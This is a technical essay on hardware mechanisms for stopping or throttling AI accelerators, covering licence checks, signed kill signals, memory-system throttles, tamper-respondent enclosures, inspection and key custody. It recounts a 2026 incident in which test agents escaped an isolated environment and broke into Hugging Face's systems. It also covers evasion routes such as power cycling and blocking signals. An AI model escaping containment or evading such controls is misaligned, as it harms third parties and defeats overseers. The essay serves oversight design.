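A design mistake would be worse than a random defect because it could stop every chip of that generation at once. This could happen if the blocks rejected valid licences under some rare condition, such as a low temperature, and no update could repair the wiring. Firmware-based licensing is weaker against an attacker, but the manufacturer could correct a mistake in it in a day. Using several block designs on one chip increases the risk, because a mistake in any of them can stop a chip that needs them all.

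### One enclosed processor instead of thousands of blocks

A competing proposal puts the check in a single, well-protected place. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that invited funders and engineers to develop the idea, describes a secure processor beside the accelerator. Instructions would have to pass through this processor before the accelerator could run them. The processor could require a current licence for computations above a certain size, and it could also enforce other rules, such as a limit on the total arithmetic in a training run.

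FlexHEG would keep its rules in certified firmware, which several governments could agree to update together, whereas the security blocks have a single rule fixed in the wiring. FlexHEG can therefore adapt to rules that nobody has thought of yet, but its off-switch depends on code, and whoever can approve new firmware can change what the switch does.

The scheme then depends on keeping the owner out of the enclosure. The memo suggests sensors that detect an intrusion and a mechanism that permanently destroys the chip in response. It also discusses a circuit that needs power to hold back the destructive charge, which goes off if the power fails. This is an extreme form of de-energise to trip. A motor stopped by a false alarm can be restarted, but a flat battery in a warehouse could destroy a shipment of working chips.

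Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the two approaches. Thousands of blocks provide redundancy, but they are spread across the chip with no protective boundary. A single processor is easier to enclose, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much passing all traffic through it would slow the accelerator. Ansari also considers the cheaper option of reusing the performance counters already in H100s. NVIDIA built these counters for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates this option the weakest against a determined opponent. Ansari suggests using the counters where operators cooperate and an enclosed processor where more assurance is necessary.

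### What exists at the end of 2026

Nobody has built an accelerator with embedded security blocks, and no chipmaker has announced one. Petrie's paper is a design study with cost estimates but no prototype, simulation or test. In April 2026 Ansari described on-chip metering, the category that includes Petrie's blocks and flexHEG, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

Earlier forecasts were more hopeful. In 2024 Petrie thought that a firmware version could reach customers within a year, and the flexHEG memo forecast convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wrote that such mechanisms could be in use by 2027. One early demonstration used real hardware, though it was not an off-switch for an accelerator. The Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security built it in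 November 2023 around an existing security module, according to an article on the website of the think tank CNAS (2024).

Even a finished design would take years to have much effect, because existing chips would not have it. Ansari cites an estimate of four years for wide enough deployment, on top of development time. Industry growth would help by shrinking the share of older chips. Petrie refers to a finding that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued for four years and every new chip had the blocks, chips without them would make up less than 4 per cent of total computing power, though that would still equal all the computing power that exists today.

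NVIDIA opposes the idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a target for attackers and a danger in hospitals, aircraft and self-driving cars, as The Decoder reports. The objection also applies to chips that stop when a licence expires, because an attacker who cannot forge a stop command could still shut down a hospital's chips by blocking their renewals for long enough.

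NVIDIA does offer a way to locate chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of their GPUs. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it is a program on the server that reads data from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA, without changing anything. It therefore cannot stop a chip, and a smuggler can choose not to install it. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, found no widely documented case in which NVIDIA, AMD or Intel had acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

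American legislation has moved in the same direction. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would reveal that a chip was somewhere it should not be but would not disable it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before going online.

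The closest thing to a working prototype is much smaller than a data-centre GPU. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that controls which jobs an accelerator may start. The gate runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, next to an ordinary processor. Normally, the processor writes the data addresses and the sizes of the matrices to multiply into the accelerator's registers one at a time, then sets a start bit, and the accelerator runs whatever job the registers specify.

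With the gate in place, the processor has no direct connection to those registers. A separate circuit board, the authority, approves each job by encrypting all 12 register writes together with a sequence number. The processor can only pass this package to the gate. The gate checks the whole package and rejects it unless its number is higher than that of every previously accepted job. If the gate accepts the package, it marks the number as used and then writes the registers itself, with the start bit last.

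El-Hadedy tested the gate with a small language model that needs 210 jobs for each pass. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. It added about 10 microseconds to the start of each job, or roughly 2 milliseconds per pass. El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that the circuit's release path follows its rules for all possible inputs.

If the authority stops approving jobs, the accelerator finishes its current one and starts no more, much as it would if the gate had an allowance that counted down. The gate makes each decision in fixed logic and runs no program. The experiment shows that a circuit can hold back unapproved work from an unmodified accelerator while adding little delay, even when the processor's software is hostile.

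El-Hadedy's work does not show that the circuit can withstand the accelerator's owner. Trusted start-up software has to load the gate's secret key, and a reset erases both the key and the record of used numbers. El-Hadedy therefore assumes that no attacker controls the FPGA's reset, clock or wiring, and leaves out physical attacks. An owner with that control could load a different key and approve any job, or rewire the FPGA to remove the gate.

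## Throttles and kill switches triggered by an outside monitor

Two 2026 designs from Princeton University let an accelerator run freely until a monitor outside it sends a signal. Circuits on the chip then stop the accelerator or slow it down. In an emergency, this is much faster than waiting for a chip's licence to expire. But if the signal is lost or blocked, the accelerator keeps running, whereas a chip with an expiring licence would eventually stop without any action.

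### A switch on the memory bus

The earlier design comes from an undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). It gives a GPU a small module that can disable or throttle its computing circuits. The module has no software interface through which the operating system or the model running on the GPU could bypass it. It taps the wires that carry data from the GPU's caches to its memory and picks out a 64-byte message sent by the monitor.

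The monitor and the module share a secret key, which the monitor uses to encrypt the message and to compute a tag, a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The module checks the tag and a replay counter, so a recorded message does not work a second time. Because a valid message toggles the switch, an operator could otherwise record the message that released the chip after one alarm and replay it to cancel the next.

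Forzani wrote the module at register-transfer level, a circuit description that software can simulate or convert into logic gates. In simulations with two small open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, the module accepted genuine messages, rejected replayed ones and toggled correctly. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or just under a microsecond at 1.41 GHz, the clock speed of an NVIDIA A100.

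Forzani estimates that the module would take up less than one part per million of a GPU's die area. On a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors, one part per million is about 80,000 transistors, or two of the security blocks that Petrie would repeat thousands of times. A single module takes up less die area than thousands of blocks but is easier to disable.

The secret key is another weakness, as in Petrie's variant with shared keys, because anyone who extracted it could forge messages that stop or release the chip. The counter also has to keep its value through a power cut, or old messages would work again after a restart.

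The module may need no software to react, but it could still depend on the operator's software to deliver the message, which arrives as data that the GPU writes to memory. If that software discards the message first, the module never receives it. Forzani also tried a covert way of delivering the message, but found that it could be detected.

### Prefill and decode

Once a valid signal arrives, the chip could slow a language model in steps by restricting the GPU's memory system, as *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The effect of each restriction depends on which of two phases the model is in.

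A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. During prefill it stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token.

The two phases strain different parts of the chip. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and the GPU has to read them from memory to use them. A typical weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The work the chip can do for each byte it reads is therefore:

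**operations per byte = 2 × tokens processed together ÷ 2 = tokens processed together**

Suppose a GPU can perform 300 trillion operations and read 2 trillion bytes per second, roughly the A100's figures. It needs to perform 150 operations for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. Prefill on a 4,096-token prompt provides 4,096 operations per byte, so arithmetic speed is the limit. Decode for a single user provides only one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units spend more than 99 per cent of the time waiting for data.

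Operators improve on this by decoding for many users in a batch, so that each weight serves all of them. A batch of 128 provides 128 operations per byte, which is almost enough. But batching does not help with attention, the step that uses earlier tokens, because each user has a separate key-value cache. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), memory bandwidth limits this step at any batch size.

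Measurements on GPUs fit this account. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that GPUs use their processing cores more heavily in prefill and their memory bandwidth more heavily in decode. Decode took most of the time for short prompts, and prefill did for long ones. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, spend a larger share of their time in decode.

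### Four circuits that slow the memory system

A GPU has several layers of memory. Each processing core has a small, fast store called shared memory. All the cores use a larger store, the L2 cache, which keeps copies of recently used data from the main memory, which is much larger and slower.

Ma and colleagues used Accel-Sim, a cycle-by-cycle GPU simulator, to look for the best place to intervene. They modelled an A100, ran one matrix multiplication typical of prefill and one typical of decode, and reduced ten resources one at a time to as little as an eighth of normal. From these they chose four throttles.

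The first throttle reduces the usable capacity of the L2 cache. Each memory address belongs to one set in the cache, and each set has 16 places, called ways, where the data can go. The throttle stops new data from entering some of the ways. When only two of the 16 ways accept new data, prefill loses 80 per cent of its speed, because many cores reuse the same blocks of data and must fetch them repeatedly from main memory. Decode loses only 3 per cent, because it uses most data once and so benefits little from caching.

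Reducing the number of sets would also shrink the cache, but in the simulation performance did not fall steadily with each reduction. At some settings the remaining addresses crowded into a few sets, so removing more sets could reduce performance less than removing fewer. Ma and colleagues rejected this option because nobody could use it to set a predictable level of performance.

The second throttle delays each request on its way to the L2 cache. At eight times the normal latency, decode loses 80 per cent of its speed but prefill loses only 3 per cent, because during prefill the cores have plenty of other calculations to do while they wait.

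A third circuit limits how often the L2 cache can respond. A counter issues one credit every few cycles, and the cache can send a response only if it has a credit. The fourth limits access to shared memory, which normally consists of 32 banks that can all respond in the same cycle. The throttle puts the banks into groups and lets only one bank in each group respond at a time. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton thesis, developed this idea and tested a circuit for it at register-transfer level.

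| Throttle | Setting at one-eighth | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache ways | 2 of 16 ways accept new data | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache latency | 8 times the normal delay | 3% | 80% |
| L2 response rate | One-eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory ports | 4 of 32 banks respond at once | 63% | 17% |

No single throttle slows both prefill and decode well. Suppose a request normally takes 1 second of prefill and 9 seconds of decode. Restricting the cache ways stretches prefill to 5 seconds but leaves decode at about 9.3, so the request takes 14.3 seconds instead of 10. The latency throttle leaves prefill almost unchanged but stretches decode to 45 seconds, for a total of 46. An outside party who didn't know what the model was doing would need to combine at least two throttles.

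If two throttles each halve the speed and act independently, together they should leave a quarter of it. In most pairs that Ma and colleagues simulated, more than a quarter remained, because one bottleneck hid the effect of the other. A few pairs reduced the speed more than expected. For example, restricting the cache ways sends more prefill traffic to main memory, so slowing main memory at the same time has a stronger effect.

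### What the circuits cost and how fast they act

Ma and colleagues estimate the cost in flip-flops. Three of the throttles need them in every L2 bank, and the modelled A100 has 40 banks:

**cache ways: flip-flops = ways × levels × banks**

**latency: flip-flops = (counter bits + request bits) × banks**

**response rate: flip-flops = (counter bits + 1 + response bits) × banks**

For a delay of up to 1,600 cycles, the latency throttle needs an 11-bit counter, which can count to 2,047, and a buffer for a 256-bit request. The total is (11 + 256) × 40, or 10,680 flip-flops. The response-rate throttle needs 10,400 flip-flops. The cache-way throttle needs 5,120 for all eight levels together, although the paper gives this figure for each level. The shared-memory throttle needs none because it only combines existing signals.

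The published flip-flop estimate for the latency throttle looks too low. It allows for one waiting request per bank, and if that request waits 1,600 cycles, those behind it wait too. The circuit would then limit bandwidth in both phases instead of only adding latency, and would probably no longer spare prefill. If requests arrive every 10 cycles, each bank would need room for 160 of them to delay each one without holding up the next. At 256 bits per request, that is about 1.6 million flip-flops across the chip, which is still a small part of a modern GPU but 150 times the published estimate.

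The throttles can change level in a single cycle, but the program takes longer to settle at its new speed. In the simulation, it took about 5,000 cycles with the deepest cut to shared memory and 5,000 to 7,000 with the response-rate throttle, or 3.5 to 5 microseconds at 1,410 MHz. It took about 80,000 cycles with the cache-way throttle, because data already in the blocked ways remains usable until the program replaces it.

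Ma and colleagues convert those 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but the correct figure is about 57 microseconds:

**80,000 ÷ 1,410,000,000 per second = 0.000057 seconds**

The slip makes their throttle look nearly a thousand times slower than it is. It has little effect on their argument, because a person or a program would take much longer than either figure to recognise dangerous behaviour and send the signal. If Forzani's module controlled the shared-memory throttle on a chip running at the A100's speed, the whole reaction would take less than 5 microseconds after the message arrived.

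### Effects on other programs

GPUs also run weather models, graphics and other non-AI programs. Slowing the chip's clocks, as existing overheating protection does, affects almost every program, so Ma and colleagues left clock speed out of their final selection. They did so even though, in the simulation, cutting the clock of the network between the cores and the cache to an eighth reduced prefill speed by 87 per cent, more than any of the four chosen throttles.

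To test whether their own throttles were more selective, they ran six NVIDIA sample programs covering scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The three L2 throttles slowed all six far less than they slowed the language model. The shared-memory throttle did the same for all but FDTD3d, a scientific program that also relies heavily on shared memory. Disabling processing cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program along with the language model.

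Six sample programs at their default settings are weak evidence for a general claim, and other work suggests there would be more exceptions. In *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era*, Pan, An and colleagues (2026) simulated GPUs made of several parts, whose useful L2 cache capacity is smaller because the parts store duplicate data. A program that analyses networks of connections ran 23 per cent slower than on an undivided chip, and ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, ran 20.7 per cent slower. Those slowdowns came from a fairly mild reduction in useful cache, and a cut to one-eighth would presumably slow such programs more.

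### How far to trust the simulation

Nobody has built any of these throttles into a chip. Ma and colleagues measured a real A100 to confirm that prefill and decode load it differently, but every figure for the throttles comes from the simulator.

Accel-Sim, a standard research simulator, has large errors in this area. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the simulator's newest version with real GPUs and found an average error of about 40 per cent on the operations that make up language models, and 57 per cent on 11 operations that depend heavily on memory. NVIDIA publishes little about how its caches work, so the simulator's designers have had to guess or simplify.

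The error can be much larger for individual programs. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) ran 143 tests on an RTX A6000, a GPU of the same generation as the A100. Accel-Sim's error was 100 per cent or more for 10 of them, and 543 per cent in the worst case.

These errors are in running times, whereas Ma and colleagues report how running time changes when a resource is reduced. If the simulator is off by the same proportion before and after the reduction, the error cancels out. That is less likely when the experiment changes the least accurate part of the model. If the remaining speed, a fifth of the original, were off by 40 per cent, the true loss would be between 72 and 88 per cent instead of 80.

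The general pattern is better supported. Pan and colleagues found that prefill tolerates added delay and that decode suffers little from a smaller L2 cache, which agrees with the two 3 per cent figures in the table. They used Accel-Sim 2.0, which was off by 13.5 per cent on average when they checked it against real H100s. An older version of Accel-Sim, adapted to resemble an H100, was off by 36 to 46 per cent on running times and by 85 per cent on the number of L2 reads. Accel-Sim 2.0 would be a good tool for repeating the throttle experiments on a newer GPU.

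Ma and colleagues also estimated the effect on three complete models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, by adding up the times of their main operations. The results followed the same pattern. In decode, the latency throttle affected attention much less than the other operations, but this hardly changed the total because attention took only a small part of the time at context lengths of at most 4,096 tokens.

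An AI agent that works for hours may have a context of 100,000 tokens or more, and attention time grows in proportion to context length. If attention takes a tenth of decode time at 2,000 tokens, it takes about 85 per cent at 100,000. A latency throttle that did not slow attention at all would then cut decode speed by only 38 per cent, not 80. Restricting main-memory bandwidth, which cut decode speed by 51 per cent in the simulation, would probably work better for such an agent.

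### How an operator could respond

Ma and colleagues consider two adversaries, an AI model with broad control of the host computer and a person who may also have physical access to the chip. They assume that neither can alter the chip's circuits, and that the signal's path to the throttles is as trustworthy as the throttles themselves. An earlier blog post by Ma also assumed secure manufacturing. Under these assumptions, the throttles have both run-time and configuration independence, because they execute no instructions and have no register that software can write to.

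The assumptions are reasonable when a data centre's owner wants to stop a runaway model, because software cannot rewire a chip and the owner has no reason to block the signal. They are much weaker if the owner is the adversary, since engineers with physical access can attack the circuits or block the signal.

An owner might be able to remove the throttle without touching the circuits, by switching the chip off and on again. The flip-flops that hold the throttle's level lose their contents when the power goes off, so this works if the chip then starts at full speed. A designer could prevent it by storing the level in non-volatile memory, or by having the chip start at its slowest setting and wait for a signed message before speeding up, which would make the throttle a kind of licence.

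Software could also work around part of the slowdown. Ma and colleagues argue that it can do little more, because the programs they tested already adapt to the available resources. But their experiments show that the effect of each throttle depends on the batch size. The latency throttle has a stronger effect than the prefill throttles on small batches and a weaker one on large batches, with the changeover somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens processed together. *SPAD* (2025) likewise found that decode depends more on computing capacity when batches are large. An operator facing only the latency throttle could therefore recover some of the lost output by serving more users in each batch. Using several throttles at once would prevent most of this recovery.

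An operator could also get around a throttle by storing the model's weights in a smaller number format, since halving the size of each weight halves the data the chip has to move. This may make the model slightly worse. Ma and colleagues would count a forced switch to a weaker model as a success, but the operator might lose very little quality for a large gain in speed.

The simplest response is to use more chips:

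**chips needed = original number ÷ (1 − loss of speed)**

An operator can make up for an 80 per cent cut by running five times as many chips, even if all of them are throttled, and for the 66 per cent cut by running about three times as many. A government or a large company could assemble that many given time, and an operator with spare chips could do it at once. The throttle would still make the work more expensive, because the chips draw power and take up space even when they are idle most of the time.

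Adding chips restores a throttled system's total output more easily than it restores the speed of any one agent. If a model normally generates 50 tokens per second and the throttle cuts this to 10, five chips running separate copies produce 50 again, but each copy still generates only 10. Operators can instead split one copy across the five chips, but the speedup is less than fivefold because the chips have to exchange data for every token. A throttle is therefore more useful against one fast agent than against a large amount of work that can run in parallel.

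### Slowing down or shutting down

Ma and colleagues prefer a throttle to a full shutdown because nobody can yet tell reliably whether a model is dangerous. An off-switch allows only a choice between doing nothing and stopping everything. If most alarms are false, the people in charge will soon demand stronger evidence before each shutdown, and may then react too late to a real one. A throttle lets them slow a suspicious model on weaker evidence and investigate while it runs.

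The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, proposes a similar scale of responses. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider measures that match the severity of the risk, from slowing a model's output or reducing its computing power to suspending it and shutting it down. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill does not require any of this to happen in hardware. It was still in committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

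However, a throttle strong enough to slow a dangerous model substantially also disrupts legitimate work. If a false alarm lasts 24 hours, a full shutdown loses 24 hours of work and an 80 per cent throttle loses about 19. A 50 per cent throttle loses only 12, but it would let a dangerous model run at half speed. Selectivity also helps little in a data centre that runs only AI, because there are few other programs on the chips to protect.

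A throttle does not always keep critical services working. If a hospital system must answer within 100 milliseconds and normally takes 40, an 80 per cent cut in speed stretches this to 200, and the system fails just as it would if it were switched off. The throttle may even be worse than a shutdown, because a backup that takes over when the main system stops responding might not react when it responds late.

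The strongest argument for a shutdown is that a throttled chip is not in a safe state, because it still carries out every computation, just more slowly. Throttling can be enough when a situation develops over days, but a network attack that takes a model six minutes at full speed takes only half an hour at one-fifth speed. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to intervene. A shutdown is also easier to verify from outside, because an inspector would find it hard to tell a throttled chip from one with little to do.

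Ma and colleagues also object that a full shutdown is a single point of failure, and NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes the same objection to kill switches in general. A throttle with one trigger shares this weakness. An attacker who stole the key could slow every chip that accepts it. That would do less damage than switching them all off, but it could still cripple the services that depend on them.

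The two reactions can also be combined, much as in a category 1 stop, where a machine brakes under power before a timer removes the power. A first signal could slow the chip at once and start a timer, and the chip would shut down when the timer ran out unless the monitor sent a second signed message to cancel the shutdown. Blocking all messages after the first would therefore cause the shutdown, though an operator could still avoid it by blocking the first message, because the timer would never start.

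## Who may trigger a shutdown and who can prevent it

The operator of an accelerator in a data centre may disagree with the people who decide when to stop it, whereas in a motor drive a comparator triggers the shutdown and no one gains from blocking its signal.

### Faults, programs and operators

A random fault, such as a cracked solder joint, is not deliberate, so engineers can estimate how often it occurs and duplicate circuits until the risk is small enough.

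A program is harder to guard against, particularly if an attacker or an AI model directs it. Configuration independence stops such a program, but register passwords do not.

The operator can run any program and can also open the case, cut the network cable and replace parts. The designs in the earlier sections differ in which of these adversaries they can resist:

| Design | Random fault | Program on the machine | Operator |
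|---|---|---|---|
| Trip circuits and fault collection units in microcontrollers | Yes | Only if trusted start-up code has locked the settings | No |
| Safe torque off with wired inputs | Yes | Yes | No, wire bridges defeat it |
| El-Hadedy's gate for accelerator jobs | Not its purpose | Yes | No, the operator could load another key |
| Throttles of Ma and colleagues | Not their purpose | Yes | Only if the operator cannot block the signal or alter the chip |
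| Petrie's licence check in firmware | Not its purpose | Yes, unless the firmware has a flaw | Partly |
| Petrie's security blocks, flexHEG | Not their purpose | Yes, on paper | Intended to, but untested |

Protection against one adversary can make another problem worse. A chip that stops when its licence runs out will still shut down if an operator blocks messages to it, but it will also shut down if a random fault cuts the network for long enough to prevent renewal. The distinction between a program and an operator can also blur, because an AI model could gain some of an operator's physical power by persuading a technician to bridge two wires.

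### What physical possession changes

Most chip security protects an owner's secrets from outsiders. An off-switch aimed at the operator reverses this, because the person holding the chip becomes the likely attacker. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which followed a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers.

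An owner can work in private for years and practise on spare chips. Laboratory instruments for examining and altering finished chips are also getting cheaper, and manufacturers need the same methods to find defects. Smaller circuits and more layers of wiring make it harder both to attack a chip and to find a circuit that someone has secretly added.

Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in firmware, and existing protections could in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack individual chips physically, with equipment anyone can buy. Governments have laboratories that can alter a single chip's circuits, but Ansari considers it implausible that they would do this thousands of times. The greater danger from a government is a hidden change made during design or manufacturing,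 which would affect every chip in a production run.

Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for one of Petrie's security blocks, because protection against physical attacks needs extra circuits. Larger blocks would not rule out the design. If each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 of them would use only 2.5 per cent of those in an H100.

For companies and private groups, Ansari argues, the protection only has to make an attack cost more than obeying the rules. The number of chips matters a great deal here:

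**attack cost per chip = cost of developing the attack ÷ number of chips + cost of work on each chip**

If an attack costs $100 million to develop and $5,000 to carry out on each chip, an attacker with 100 chips would pay about $1 million per chip, and one with 10,000 chips would pay $15,000. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips, so that a successful attack works on only some of them. They also note that accelerators stay in use for only about three years. If each new generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to keep paying the development cost.

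### Sealed enclosures and tamper response

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of protection. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting a secret key. They reserve "tamper-proof" for hardware that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat.

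A tamper-respondent enclosure works much like a monitor and a trip circuit. A fine mesh of wires surrounds the chip, or a small transmitter fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures their reflections. If someone opens the enclosure, the readings change, and a circuit can then delete the key that the chip needs to start, as some commercial security modules already do, or blow internal fuses. In the most drastic proposals, the circuit would destroy the silicon.

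The sensors need power, so an attacker might wait until the chip is off. One defence is to add batteries, and another is to keep the chip powered even during shipment. A third, which needs no battery, is for the chip to measure tiny manufacturing differences in its enclosure at each start and calculate a key from them. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements, so the chip calculates the wrong key and cannot decrypt the data it needs. This resembles de-energise to trip, because the attacker gains nothing from removing the power.

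Most research on such enclosures concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI accelerator gives off hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must let heat out without giving anyone a way in. A sealed enclosure also keeps out the technicians who replace faulty parts.

False alarms would be a problem at this scale. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in 1,000 years, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 100 a year, or two a week. Losing two chips a week might be tolerable, but each false alarm would also interrupt a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues therefore expect buyers to want proof of high reliability before accepting such enclosures.

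### Inspection and the state of the technology

A tamper-evident seal needs an inspector, but not one who examines every chip. If an operator has tampered with a certain share of the chips and the inspector picks chips at random, then:

**chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share tampered with)^(number inspected)**

If the share is 1 per cent, examining 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it is 0.1 per cent, the inspector must examine about 3,000 for the same chance. Small-scale cheating is hard to find, but it frees few chips. The calculation assumes that the seals show every attack and that the operator has not hidden any chips elsewhere.

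Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A government that attacks its own chips may succeed, but the attack should leave evidence that others can find. Inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous, yet they are among the few measures that need no new technology. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale, and these bear most directly on stopping or tracking a chip:

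| Mechanism | Rating | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist |
| Cloud company cuts off a customer | Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist |
| Location check by software | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype |
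| Remote disabling | Requires R&D, politically speculative | Plausible, but no working prototype; many states would object |
| Several parties jointly approve a training run | Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it |

Both measures that are ready today depend on people. One requires a cloud company to decide to cut off its customer, and the other requires an inspector to get into the building.

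### How long the decision takes

The inequality for a motor drive compares the time to detect a fault and react with the time until it can cause harm. When people decide whether to react, the inequality gains a term:

**detection time + decision time + reaction time < time until harm**

An incident in July 2026 shows how large the new term can be. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because they inferred that it might hold material relevant to their test.

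OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds the date Hugging Face cut off the intruders.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside OpenAI's research network, and staff trace it to the test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server | OpenAI takes the server offline, then resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
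| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cuts their access on 13 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity at OpenAI | OpenAI investigates |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI stops the test and blocks it from running again |
| 25 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
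| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version of the model still running | OpenAI shuts it down |

The agents ran their first known command on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July. More than eight days, or roughly 720,000 seconds, passed before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. The fastest throttle in the Princeton simulations takes effect in about 5 microseconds, but after a delay that long, a switch that took a full second would have worked practically as well.

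OpenAI owned the test, had staff on call and could stop the programs with ordinary software. On 27 June it had an alert and a correct explanation of where the activity came from, but staff did not judge the activity serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The response on 5 July stopped one server, but the tests resumed two days later and the agents found another way out the next day. Resuming the tests was like restarting a motor drive before anyone has repaired the cable. The version found on 29 July points to a further difficulty, which is that having a switch on every chip does not identify the chips that are running the model.

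Stopping OpenAI's accelerators would have stopped the agents, but it would not have recovered the data they had copied or removed programs they had left on other computers. Stopping the agents earlier would therefore have helped far more than having a faster switch.

OpenAI has since set a time limit on the decision. Its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning and actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a system that ends a test if nobody responds, the same idea as the recovery timer in Infineon's AURIX chips.

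A response within an hour would have been quick enough to limit this attack, because the agents needed nearly 13 hours to get from their first command on one server to administrative control across several groups of Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the test also continued after an alert two weeks before the break-in.

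### Who holds the keys

Whoever holds the signing key can command a chip that acts on signed messages. If there is only one holder, a single theft or corrupt official is enough for the key to be misused. Requiring several holders to sign reduces this risk but makes it more likely that a signature is missing when it is needed.

Suppose each of three holders has a 1 per cent chance of misusing or losing control of a key in a given year, and a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable when a signature is needed. If these events are independent, the chances are:

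| Signatures required | Wrongful approval | No approval when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder only | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two out of three key holders to agree is a good compromise, as it was for safety channels. Common causes are a risk here too, since three holders who keep their keys in the same product, or answer to the same government, can fail together.

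The consequences also depend on whether the signature orders a stop or renews a licence. A wrongly approved stop order shuts down harmless chips, and a missing signature lets a dangerous chip keep running. With licences, a wrongful approval lets the dangerous chip run, and a missing signature shuts down harmless ones. Requiring all holders to sign would therefore let any one of them block a stop order or, under a licence scheme, shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

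Petrie and others have suggested that governments could share control through licences that need the approval of all or most of a group of states. If three out of five must sign, two governments cannot shut down the other three's chips by refusing, but three can shut down everyone's. Ansari compares joint control with the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and notes that nobody has built a prototype. It is still unclear who should choose the signatories, or what should happen when one does not answer.

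Losing the authoriser's private key can do as much damage as having it stolen. Petrie's security blocks have the matching public key built into their wiring, so if the private key is lost, no one can issue new licences and every chip stops when its allowance runs out. Backup copies reduce this risk but make the key easier to steal. The authoriser could instead split the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to sign, or the chipmaker could build in a second public key for emergencies.

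With a stop command, a lost key would be a latent fault. The chips would keep running normally, and the key holders might discover the loss only in an emergency. The holders would need to practise regularly, for example by stopping a few spare chips.

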